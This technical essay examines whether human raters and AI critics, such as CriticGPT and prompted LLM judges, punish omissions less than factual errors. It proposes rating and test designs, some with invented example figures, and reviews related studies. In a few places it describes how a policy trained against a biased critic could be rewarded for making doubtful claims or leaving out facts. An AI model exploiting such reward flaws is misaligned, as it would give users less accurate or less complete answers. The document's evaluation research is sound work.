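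Noticing also depended on tone, as the errors that crowdworkers overlooked in assertive answers showed. Hosking and colleagues measured this by comparing the crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotation of a subset. In cautious answers, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. So a confident error can escape a reviewer much as an omission does, which reduces the advantage of leaving a doubtful claim out instead of asserting it. (The crowdworkers' dislike of hedged wording is a separate matter from whether they noticed the errors.)

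In another test, they showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The swap made the answers irrelevant but no less true, yet the crowdworkers also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression led people to assume other faults. Reviewers who are asked to list an answer's faults may therefore report errors that aren't there.

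### A rating study that separates the two effects

No study described here plants errors and omissions of equal severity, then measures both whether reviewers notice them and whether they lower the score. A tester could run such a study as follows.

1. Start from correct, complete answers. For each, write one version with a false claim and one with a fact missing. In the warfarin answer, the limit of four tablets could become eight in one version and disappear from the other.

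2. Match the faults for severity. Being told a limit of eight may be more dangerous than being told none, so altering and deleting the same fact doesn't guarantee equal severity. Several people who know the subject should grade every fault against a written rubric, and the tester should then pair errors with omissions of the same grade. One grader isn't enough. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from hospital summaries. At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71. Nor can the person or model that writes the faults grade them, since every error that Corbière and colleagues planted was meant to be significant.

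3. Check that each deleted fact has really gone. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note 126 times, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

4. Show each reviewer one version of each answer, and over the session a mixture of errors, omissions and unaltered answers. The unaltered answers reveal how often reviewers report faults that aren't there.

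5. Ask for the score first and the faults afterwards. For an error, the reviewer highlights the passage. For an omission, they write down the missing fact or mark it in the source, as the translators' interface in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows. An omission should count as noticed only if the reviewer names the planted one. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) shows why, with a medical answer that a clinician and a language model both judged incomplete. The clinician wanted advice about not dropping weights on the abdomen, and the model wanted warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia.

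6. Vary the conditions. Give some reviewers two minutes and others ten, and within each group give a third of them nothing else, a third a source text and a third a checklist of facts that the answer should contain.

7. Tell a separate group about the fault before they score the answer. Reviewers who notice faults unaided may be stricter in general, so their scores alone would mix strictness with the weight they give to each fault.

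The checklist condition is likely to matter most. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions against rubrics written by physicians. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost and false statements for 11%. With a rubric like this, answers lose points for many omissions that an unaided reviewer might never think of. The 89% reflects both the number of omissions and the points lost for each, so it doesn't show how harshly each omission was punished.

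The results might look like this, with invented figures for reviewers who have two minutes and no source or checklist:

| Measurement | Errors | Omissions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults that reviewers name | 30% | 15% | 2.0 |
| Points lost when reviewers know about the fault | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Points lost when nobody has told them | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The bottom row gives R. An R of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 0.67 if the scores include no bonus for correct claims. In this example, the product of the first two ratios is also 3, so differences in noticing and severity explain the whole imbalance. If R differed greatly from that product, reviewers would be reacting to something else, such as a general distrust of short answers. A checklist that raised the share of omissions noticed to 30% would halve R to 1.5 and lower the threshold to 0.33, if the other figures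 stayed the same. When reviewers notice hardly any omissions, the number of points lost for omissions is close to zero and R becomes very unstable. The tester should therefore report both losses, with their margins of error, alongside R.

### What would refute the first link

R should be measured in the kind of people who supply training ratings, working with their usual time and instructions. The claim about omissions fails if the whole 95% confidence interval for R lies below a limit set in advance. A limit of 1.25 would be reasonable. With no bonus, it corresponds to a threshold of only 0.20, and a policy loses little of value by leaving out claims less likely than that to be true. An interval from 0.8 to 4 would not refute the claim. An interval entirely above 2 would confirm it in its most important form, because reviewers would then be rewarding answers that leave out claims more likely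 true than false.

Biro and colleagues found that reviewers noticed errors and omissions equally often. That isn't enough to refute the claim that reviewers punish errors more, because the same reviewers might still take more marks off for errors. Nor would a low R among physicians show that a critic trained on crowdworkers' ratings is free of this bias. The claim about needless hedges and caveats could be true or false independently, and testing it requires further versions of each answer that add only a hedge or only a caveat.

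## How human ratings shape a trained critic

When people rate a critic's comments instead of the answers, an omission in an answer goes unpenalized only if the critic doesn't mention it and the rater doesn't notice. CriticGPT is the best case for studying this because OpenAI describes each step of its training.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT reviews Python code that ChatGPT wrote for real requests. For most of the training data, McAleese and colleagues had contractors "tamper" with the code by inserting a subtle bug, then describe the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The bug had to be hard to find, so contractors checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

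The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Language models wrote three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain an invented problem?
- How concise was it?
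- How good was it overall, compared with the other three?

The reward model learned to predict the overall rating. Contractors had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks, but each decided how to weigh missed bugs against false complaints. The reward model also learned from ordinary comparisons of ChatGPT's answers, so it could pick up people's habits in judging answers as well as critiques.

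### Where omissions could drop out

McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether CriticGPT overlooks missing content. The weaknesses below are inferences from the design.

The first is the need to quote a passage for each comment. CriticGPT can get round this by quoting a nearby line, as in the encryption sample, but only when the missing step has an obvious neighbour. If a user asks for two functions and gets one, no line is a natural place for the complaint. (The format should matter less for a short reply such as "Yes, paracetamol is safe with warfarin", where a critic could quote the whole sentence and add the dose limit.)

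The training bugs are another possible weakness. A contractor can insert a bug by deleting a safety check as well as by altering a line, but McAleese and colleagues don't report how many bugs were deletions. The proportion of deletions matters because CriticGPT became specialised in the bugs it trained on. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and the researchers observed that it "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the inserted bugs. If contractors seldom deleted anything, missing code could be one of those types. But contractors needed bugs that an AI critic would miss, and deletions may have worked well if those critics were as poor at finding omissions as the models Chen and colleagues tested.

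McAleese and colleagues also acknowledge that real bugs can be spread across many lines and hard to localise, and that they didn't investigate such cases. A missing component is even harder to localise because there are no lines to point to.

The rating procedure had safeguards against this. The contractor knew what the inserted bug was, so a critique that missed it couldn't pass as complete. If the bug was a deletion, the contractor also knew what the code should have contained, which most reviewers of ordinary answers don't. Contractors saw four critiques together, so they could use a problem named in one to spot omissions in the others.

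These safeguards are weaker for a fault that nobody inserted and no critique mentions, because the contractor has to find it unaided to mark a critique down for missing it. Contractors agreed with one another more on whether a critique caught the inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive, so the comprehensiveness scores are probably noisier. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in tests where GPT-4 stood in for the human raters, so dropping the inserted bugs isn't an obvious improvement.

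### Fewer false complaints, more missed bugs

A critic faces a trade-off between precision, the share of its complaints that are real, and recall, the share of real problems it finds. CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone had higher precision than standard ChatGPT but could have lower recall. McAleese and colleagues attributed the lower recall to conservatism and less computing.

The rating questions may be one reason for the conservatism. An extra comment can lower a critique's score on three of them, by adding a nitpick, an invented problem or more words, and it helps only if it identifies a real problem. A critic that has found the inserted bug may therefore score best by stopping there. However, the ratings may not have caused the lower recall, since CriticGPT beat a comparably trained ChatGPT on both measures.

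The researchers' remedy was a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). The procedure forces the critic to begin a quotation from the code, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another quotation onto each of these and samples again. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

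Suppose a critique with two quotations scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.4. The longer critique is chosen if λ, the bonus per quotation, is above 0.2. Raising λ therefore catches more real bugs but also produces more false complaints, and developers can change it without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave between two and five quotations on average, and used the setting that averaged four as the standard. They don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

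FSBS may help less with omissions than with errors, because λ rewards quotations. Between rounds, the procedure also deletes a closing paragraph that quotes nothing. In the published samples such paragraphs are only sign-offs, but a general remark that the program lacks something would be deleted too.

### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers roughly extrapolate that an ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the catch rate of CriticGPT without FSBS. The critics also caught about 54% of the bugs in a particularly hard group, the tenth of cases where a classifier trained to detect tampering was most confidently wrong.

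Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. This preference can't show that CriticGPT's critiques were more complete, since raters also care about style and false complaints. CriticGPT made more nitpicks and invented more bugs than the human reviewers did. OpenAI's announcement also gives a figure of 63%, but for how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to ChatGPT's.

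In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT without FSBS on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique pointed out a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

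The two percentages have different denominators. The 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, whereas the 6% comes from re-rating answers rated flawless in general. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, its critiques would have exposed problems in 6% of the total, the same share as plain re-rating, but reviewers would have read only a quarter as many answers. The test shows that the critic could direct reviewers to faults they had overlooked, but it doesn't show how many of those faults were omissions.

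Because of the cost, McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but noted that it might not, because a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings. A tendency to overlook missing code would be one such bias.

### An earlier critic that mostly reported omissions

Critiques from CriticGPT's predecessor at OpenAI did point out omissions. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to imitate human-written critiques, without using reinforcement learning. The main task was to criticise a summary of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique says it should mention that the setting is a video game.

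The labellers sorted critiques into categories, including "coverage" for missing information and "accuracy" for false information. In one version of the data collection, they also had to highlight evidence in the summary for accuracy critiques and in the source passage for coverage critiques, so they could link an omission to specific text.

Most of the model's critiques were about coverage. With these critiques, labellers found about 50% more faults, and the biggest increase was in coverage. In summaries that people had written to mislead, with either a subtle error or an easily overlooked omission, labellers found the intended fault 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. Saunders and colleagues don't split these figures by type of fault. They checked whether the help had led labellers to accept bad critiques, and the share of critiques that the summaries' writers considered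 valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without).

So human data can produce a critic that reports omissions readily. Comparing this critic with CriticGPT doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, because the two projects used different tasks, formats and training methods. Omissions are also easier to find in summaries, because the source is available for comparison.

For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), annotators listed what each answer left out and cited the source sentences that contained it. They marked each omission as a missing answer or as missing background of major or minor importance. A tester can check whether a critic's training data cover omissions by looking for a similar field that records missing information.

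### Newer critics that learn from people

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to imitate free-text feedback on about 82,000 answers. Annotators wrote two to ten sentences on how helpful an answer was and didn't have to quote anything, so they could mention an omission as easily as an error. Other annotators then edited some of the answers to follow the feedback. Edited coding answers grew by an average of 782 characters, which the researchers attribute partly to added explanations and to handling special cases that the original code missed.

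Their method of cleaning the data may discard comments that point out omissions, though. Three to five people reviewed each answer, and the researchers kept the three reviews whose overall judgements agreed best, because they had found that a lone dissenter was usually mistaken. But if only one reviewer in five knows that the warfarin answer lacks a dose limit and marks it down, the researchers would drop that review, and the critic would not be trained on the comment.

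In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a critic of mathematical proofs on scores from mathematical experts, using a rubric that includes omissions. A complete proof scores 1, a sound proof with omitted details or minor errors scores 0.5, and a proof with severe omissions or fatal errors scores 0. The critic lists the faults it finds and gives a score, and its reward falls as that score moves away from the experts' score.

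A critic trained this way could give the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check the listed faults, and multiplied the first reward by its verdict. This second model looks only for false complaints. Its instructions are to accept a review that finds no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because it skips a step:

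| Critic's review | Reward for the score | Verdict on the listed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the skipped step, scores 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the skipped step and one invented fault, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports nothing, scores 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only invented faults, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the critic is unsure whether a skipped step matters in an otherwise complete proof. Without the second model, reporting the step earns more on average if the critic is over 50% sure that it matters. With the second model, the threshold is 67%, because a false report now earns nothing. For an omission severe enough to reduce the score to 0, the threshold is 50% either way. The second model therefore makes the critic somewhat more reluctant to report small omissions but not serious ones. In practice, the average verdict on the critic's reviews rose from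 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores stayed as accurate as before, so there is no sign that it simply stopped reporting omissions.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced expert labels. A proof received full marks if repeated reviews found no legitimate fault. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but a proof with an omission that every review missed would enter the data as complete.

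### Critics that learn from outcomes

Other developers reward a critic based on the revisions its critique leads to. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a model revises its answer in response to the critique, and the critic's reward is the share of revisions that a judge prefers to the original. This could help with omissions, because once a revision adds the dose limit, the judge can compare the two versions and see what the original left out. The judge must still recognise that the addition is true and useful.

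In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead reward the critic for the gain in a task's score, and train the critic and the policy together. Their reward gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. If we ignore a small smoothing term, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 brings about 12 times as much reward as one from 0.10 to 0.15. A critic therefore gets a large reward for spotting the last missing piece of a nearly finished task, provided the task's score depends on that piece.

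Critics for mathematics often learn from whether a solution is correct. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards the critic for judging correctness accurately and for improving the solution, while *Critique-RL* (2025) trains the critic first to detect errors and then to make useful suggestions. If the reward depends only on the final answer, neither approach rewards the critic for reporting a missing step in a solution that reaches the right result.

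*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) also uses inserted errors, in training a small critic to detect mistakes in how answers use data from tables. The critic learns from verified yes-or-no labels instead of human ratings, and rules insert four types of mistake into some of the training answers. As with CriticGPT, the choice of inserted mistakes could determine which ones the critic learns to find.

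Outcome measures can also miss omissions. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for coding agents partly on "code survival", the share of an agent's added or modified lines that remain in the final merged version. An agent that writes half of what the user wanted can score 100% if those lines survive, and one that writes nothing gets no survival label.

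They supplement this with labels that a language model assigned to about 150,000 pieces of work, which cover omissions such as unfinished code and skipped tests. But the labelling model was told to report a fault only with specific evidence, preferably a short quotation, and to assume there was none if unsure. The examples of unfinished code are also things a reader can see, such as "TODO" notes and empty functions. On coding benchmarks, work labelled as unfinished or poorly tested was 15 to 21 percentage points less likely to succeed, so the labels capture something that matters for success. They may still miss a feature that the agent left out without leaving any sign of the omission.

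A critic can also learn to say less when no human rates its work. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade each comment in a critique, and they preferred critiques with fewer flawed comments. Faults that a critique missed did not count against it. The researchers then kept only the pairs in which the preferred critique also led to better revisions, which should remove many critiques that were preferred only because they were brief.

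In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) accepted somewhat lower recall from OpenAI's later code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. In their formula, a comment is worth making if the expected saving from catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. If catching a bug would save ten hours, checking takes one hour and a false alarm wastes another two, the reviewer should comment when the comment is more than 25% likely to be right. If catching the bug would save only three hours, the threshold rises to 60%. They measured recall on problems that people had already identified, so an omission that people overlook would not lower the measured recall.

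Trębacz and colleagues argue that a critic used to train a policy should instead catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms. They warn that optimising a policy too strongly against such a critic may make its outputs "overly cautious", but they report no measurements of this.

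## Testing whether a critic notices what is missing

A tester can delete facts from an answer and check whether the critic's score falls. This shows whether the critic notices omissions, including those that human reviewers overlook. The method works for any critic that returns a score, including a reward model, although most published results come from prompted judges.

### Building the test answers

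1. List the facts that a complete answer needs, working from a source and not from the answer under test. Fox and colleagues, who studied clinical notes, had a language model list the facts in each consultation's transcript without seeing any note. On consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists. Its lists were also much longer (42 facts per consultation against 24), so they built the test only from facts whose absence would make a note deficient. Otherwise a critic could fail the test for ignoring trivia.

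2. Grade each fact by what could happen if the answer got it wrong or left it out. Fox and colleagues' rubric calls a fact critical if the fault could change what a clinician does or remove a safeguard, such as advice on when to come back. Two models grading without a rubric agreed little more than chance would produce (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Two models using the rubric reached 0.66.

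3. Write a complete version. A reference answer may have gaps of its own. In an audit of 98 notes by clinicians, Fox and colleagues found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note, and an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A model did the auditing to a strict standard, so the counts are debatable, but a tester who trusts such references will often compare two incomplete answers.

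4. Delete one fact and check that no restatement survives. About a third of the facts in Fox and colleagues' notes appeared in more than one place. Whoever checks the deletion should see only the edited answer. When the researchers' checking model also had the transcript, it rejected deletions on the grounds that the fact was still in the transcript.

5. Make a control version containing an error of the same severity. The simplest way is to falsify the fact that the other version lacks, provided the false statement gets the same grade. Deletion also shortens the answer, and a critic that likes long answers might lower the score without noticing what has gone. A further version, with an unimportant sentence of similar length removed, shows how much of the drop comes from length.

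6. Score every version separately, and repeat the scoring if the results vary. A critic that writes comments needs a way to report an omission without quoting a passage. In the judge format that Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, used for medical answers, a false statement comes with an excerpt and an omission with only an explanation.

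The test should give the critic the same material it will have in training, because this can decide the result. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI system had three passages to work from and replied that they didn't settle the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. In a larger test of whether judges could spot unsupported claims, all three judges did better with the source than any of them did without it.

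A reward model usually sees only the question and the answer. If it doesn't penalise the warfarin reply for omitting the dose limit, it may not have any information about that limit. Scoring the same versions with and without the source shows whether the model lacked the information or had it and still missed the omission.

### From scores to a penalty ratio

One useful measurement is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the critic scores the flawed version below the complete one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Another is single-answer detection, the share of flawed answers that the critic flags when it sees them alone. This means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of complete answers that the critic flags. The tester can also calculate the penalty ratio R from the average score drops.

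Here are invented scores out of 10 for six questions:

| Question | Complete answer | Important fact deleted | Same fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 7.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

The critic scores the incomplete answer lower than the complete one on three questions, the same on two and higher on one. Its paired discrimination on omissions is therefore (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67, compared with 5.5/6, or 0.92, on errors. If it flags every answer that scores 6 or less, it flags all six false answers, but only one of the six incomplete answers and one of the six complete ones. So the critic can sometimes rank a complete answer above an incomplete one, but its flags don't help find omissions in single answers.

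The average drop is 2.5 points for an error and 0.5 for an omission, so R is 5. By the earlier formula, a policy scores best by stating such a fact only when its probability of being correct is above 80%. Both flawed versions concern the same fact, so both lose any bonus for stating it correctly, and the threshold already accounts for that bonus. If the control contained an unrelated error instead, the tester would need to estimate the bonus separately.

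Six questions are far too few for a real test. With 100 questions and omission drops that vary as much as these, the 95% interval for the average omission drop would run from about 0.3 to 0.7 points. R could then be anywhere from 3.6 to 8.3, even if the tester knew the average drop for errors exactly.

A critic that screens answers one at a time needs good single-answer detection. For a critic used in training, paired discrimination and R matter more, because training depends on how the critic scores one answer relative to another.

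### How prompted judges did

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single fault. Their main results cover 293 omissions and 202 controls with an added or altered claim. The judge was a GPT-family model that read the transcript and the note, and they gave it no room to reason before answering. They tested eight designs, which combined three choices:

- whether to check only that the transcript supported the note, or also that nothing important was missing
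- whether to answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10
- whether to ask the judge once, or eight times and combine the answers

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Poor results on omissions are unsurprising for the four designs that had no instruction to look for missing content, but the four with that instruction still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

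The judges did even worse on single notes. The best design, which checked completeness and combined eight scores, flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes-or-no judges with the completeness instruction flagged 40% to 42% of incomplete notes, but also 32% of complete ones.

The controls make the gap look somewhat too large, because nearly all of them contained critical errors, while only about half of the omissions were critical. On critical omissions alone, the best design scored 0.68, which narrows its gap from 0.31 to 0.26. The controls also came from an earlier build of the test, while most of the omissions were new. Using only the new omissions widened the gap slightly, to 0.33, but nobody has tested controls built by the new method. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, since the same design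 scored 0.83 on errors that physicians had labelled for another project.

The gap also appeared when Fox and colleagues ran two of the designs on a Gemini-family model, which scored 0.95 and 0.96 on errors and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The better design detected some omissions in single notes, flagging about 20% of incomplete notes and 1% to 4% of complete ones. The model always reasons before answering, so the improvement might come from the reasoning or from the model itself.

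The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output, and the study tests Composo's own production judge. The company didn't hide that its judge did badly on omissions, with a paired discrimination of 0.52. But it also designed one of the methods the paper recommends, so an independent replication would be valuable.

These are all prompted judges, so the results don't show that reward models share the weakness, or that human ratings cause it. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) comes closer because it tested existing reward models as well as prompted judges on whether they could tell complete from incomplete justifications for decisions made under rules. The researchers found enough limitations that they trained new reward models specifically on completeness. Between 25% and 77% of correct decisions in the study had incomplete justifications, depending on the model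 that wrote them, so rewarding only correct decisions would leave many omissions unpenalized.

### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

Fox and colleagues tried several standard ways of improving a judge. Asking it to check completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.05, as did asking for a score instead of a yes or no. Asking eight times instead of once added 0.04. On single notes, the completeness instruction made the judge flag more notes, both complete and incomplete, and the switch to scores made it flag fewer of both. These changes mainly moved the threshold for flagging a note and did little to help the judge tell incomplete notes from complete ones.

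Composo's production judge had an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, compared with 13.1% when the line was deleted, while the share of complete notes wrongly flagged stayed at 12.1%. No other change of wording improved detection without a measured increase in false alarms.

The researchers also used an automatic optimiser to rewrite the prompts. Its best prompt for checking individual facts improved paired discrimination by 5 points on the 20 consultations used to choose between candidate prompts, but did 2 points worse than the original prompt on 47 consultations kept out of the optimisation. Tuning a critic to notice omissions therefore requires a final test on questions that weren't used in the tuning.

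### Why an absence is hard to detect

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The paper suggests that one possible explanation for missed deletions is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to other parts. Roughly, every piece of text has a "key", and the model finds relevant pieces by matching against these keys. A deleted sentence has no key, so the model has nothing to match.

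The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The researchers scored each model on F1, which combines precision and recall. The best model averaged 71% and the worst 15%, although a simple program could do the task perfectly. Three of the models also took a reverse test, in which they looked for inserted lines instead of deleted ones. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. The models were from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the contrast between insertions and deletions is large.

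To test the attention explanation, Fu and colleagues put a visible marker wherever they had deleted a line. The scores of three models rose by an average of 42% relative to their earlier scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, went from 67% to 83%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where the gap is, so the model only has to find the matching place in the original and copy the line.

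If the explanation is right, critics' tendency to miss omissions need not come from human ratings. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught errors and omissions about equally often, which also suggests that models didn't simply learn this tendency from people. Better raters might then do little to fix it, unless the training data or the format gives the critic something specific to look for.

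### Listing the facts and then checking each one

A critic can check for omissions by first listing the facts the answer should include, then looking for each one. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" names a specific fact to search for, unlike "Is anything important missing?" Markers showing where facts were left out can't help a critic in real use, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing.

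Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method. The first is a pipeline in which one model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest, and further calls check whether the note contains each fact. It flags a note if any critical fact is absent. The second is a single prompt, written by the optimiser, that tells the judge to list the facts and check them in one call. This version flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, and it worked well only when the judge had room to reason.

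| Method | Paired discrimination on omissions | Paired discrimination on errors | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Composo's production judge | 0.52 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Pipeline | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single call caught more omissions than the pipeline, including 59% of critical ones against the pipeline's 40%, and cost about a tenth as much per note. Its flag rates come from a majority vote over three runs. The pipeline raised fewer false alarms, and its flags identify the missing fact. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the data, but the pipeline's rule still worked on omissions they hadn't used to devise it, catching 27.8% of them.

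The list explains only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on each fact raised it to 0.79. Even with the list, the judge giving an overall score used only four different scores across 198 notes, so a single missing fact often did not change the score.

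Averaging the separate verdicts also loses much of the information in them. One missing fact among 38 lowers the average by less than 3 percentage points, and complete notes averaged only 2.4 points higher than incomplete ones. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes in a held-out sample, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

The pipeline resembles the method used to build the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. But a cruder method with different prompts and its own list of facts did equally well on paired discrimination, so the advantage probably isn't specific to the pipeline. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which judgement came from which, the physician agreed with the pipeline every time, though this physician was an author of the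 paper.

The pipeline is sensitive to omissions but scores poorly on errors, because adding a false claim doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. It therefore needs a separate check for errors. Otherwise, a policy trained against it would be rewarded for making doubtful claims.

Neither method reliably detects an omission when the note states the fact elsewhere. Of 57 such cases, the pipeline flagged none and the single call flagged four. The other mention was usually under a different heading. For example, the examination section might leave out a finding that the diagnosis later cites. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since a reader of the whole note can still find the information. A tester should report these cases separately.

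Thresholds set on the test notes also failed on real ones. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of those without one, while the single call flagged 85% and 44%. Some notes without a verified omission may still have had one, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single call flagged 32% of the notes with a verified omission and 5% of those without one.

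### When the critic must think of the missing fact itself

The transcript contained every fact that Fox and colleagues' methods had to list. A critic judging the warfarin reply may have no such source and have to recall the dose limit.

In a similar task, Chen and colleagues showed models lists of words with a given meaning and asked which words to add or remove. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some lacked two right ones. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones, a six- to sevenfold difference. A larger model recovered 38% of the missing words, largely by suggesting more words, and it also proposed more than five unnecessary words for every list that was already correct.

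GPT-5.1's results show even more clearly why false alarms matter. In an easier task, it saw all 15 candidate words and a simple rule for choosing among them, such as whether a word contains a double letter. It caught 94% of the wrong additions and 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct lists and adding words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarm rates leaves an advantage over indiscriminate editing of 30 percentage points for additions and only 9 for omissions, and the true advantage for omissions could be zero.

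A reviewer who only removes flagged items can't repair an omission. Suppose a list should have ten entries but contains only eight of them, plus three wrong ones. Removing the wrong entries raises the share of correct entries from 73% to 100%, but the list still lacks two, however many times the review is repeated. Similarly, a policy that revises its answers by deleting whatever the critic flags will become more accurate but not more complete.

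Chen and colleagues also checked whether instruction training had taught models to give short lists. They asked two versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, one with instruction training and one without, to list the words that fit a rule. The version without instruction training listed more words, an average of 8.5 against 6.8, when the correct lists averaged 4.9, but the two versions were equally accurate. At least for this model, feedback that rewarded brevity didn't cause the difficulty in producing a complete list. However, the experiment tested writing lists, and a critic's habits in reviewing them could have a different cause.

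### Larger judges and judges that reason

Letting a judge reason before it answers helps, but how much depends on the prompt. When Fox and colleagues gave one of their basic judges a reasoning budget, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge prompted specifically to find omissions barely improved. Even with both reasoning and the list of facts, the best ordinary judge reached only 0.70, compared with 0.79 for separate verdicts without reasoning. Reasoning also improved error detection, which widened the gap between errors and omissions, although this comparison included only 20 errors. Discrimination remained at chance for omissions with a surviving restatement.

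Fu and colleagues found that reasoning improved scores by 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens (pieces of words) per document, more than the average length of the input. They suspect that some models were rewriting the whole document to find the gaps. This method can work when the model has the original to copy, but not when a critic has to determine what a good answer should have contained.

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning helped most when a compact rule defined the complete list. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1 could list the words that fit a rule almost as accurately as it could judge words one by one, though this experiment didn't compare spotting omissions with spotting errors. No such rule exists for writing tests for computer programs. On that task, reasoning reduced the gap between writing the tests and judging the programs from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, and didn't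 help GPT-5.1. Deciding what a medical answer should include is probably more like writing program tests, because no short rule generates the list.

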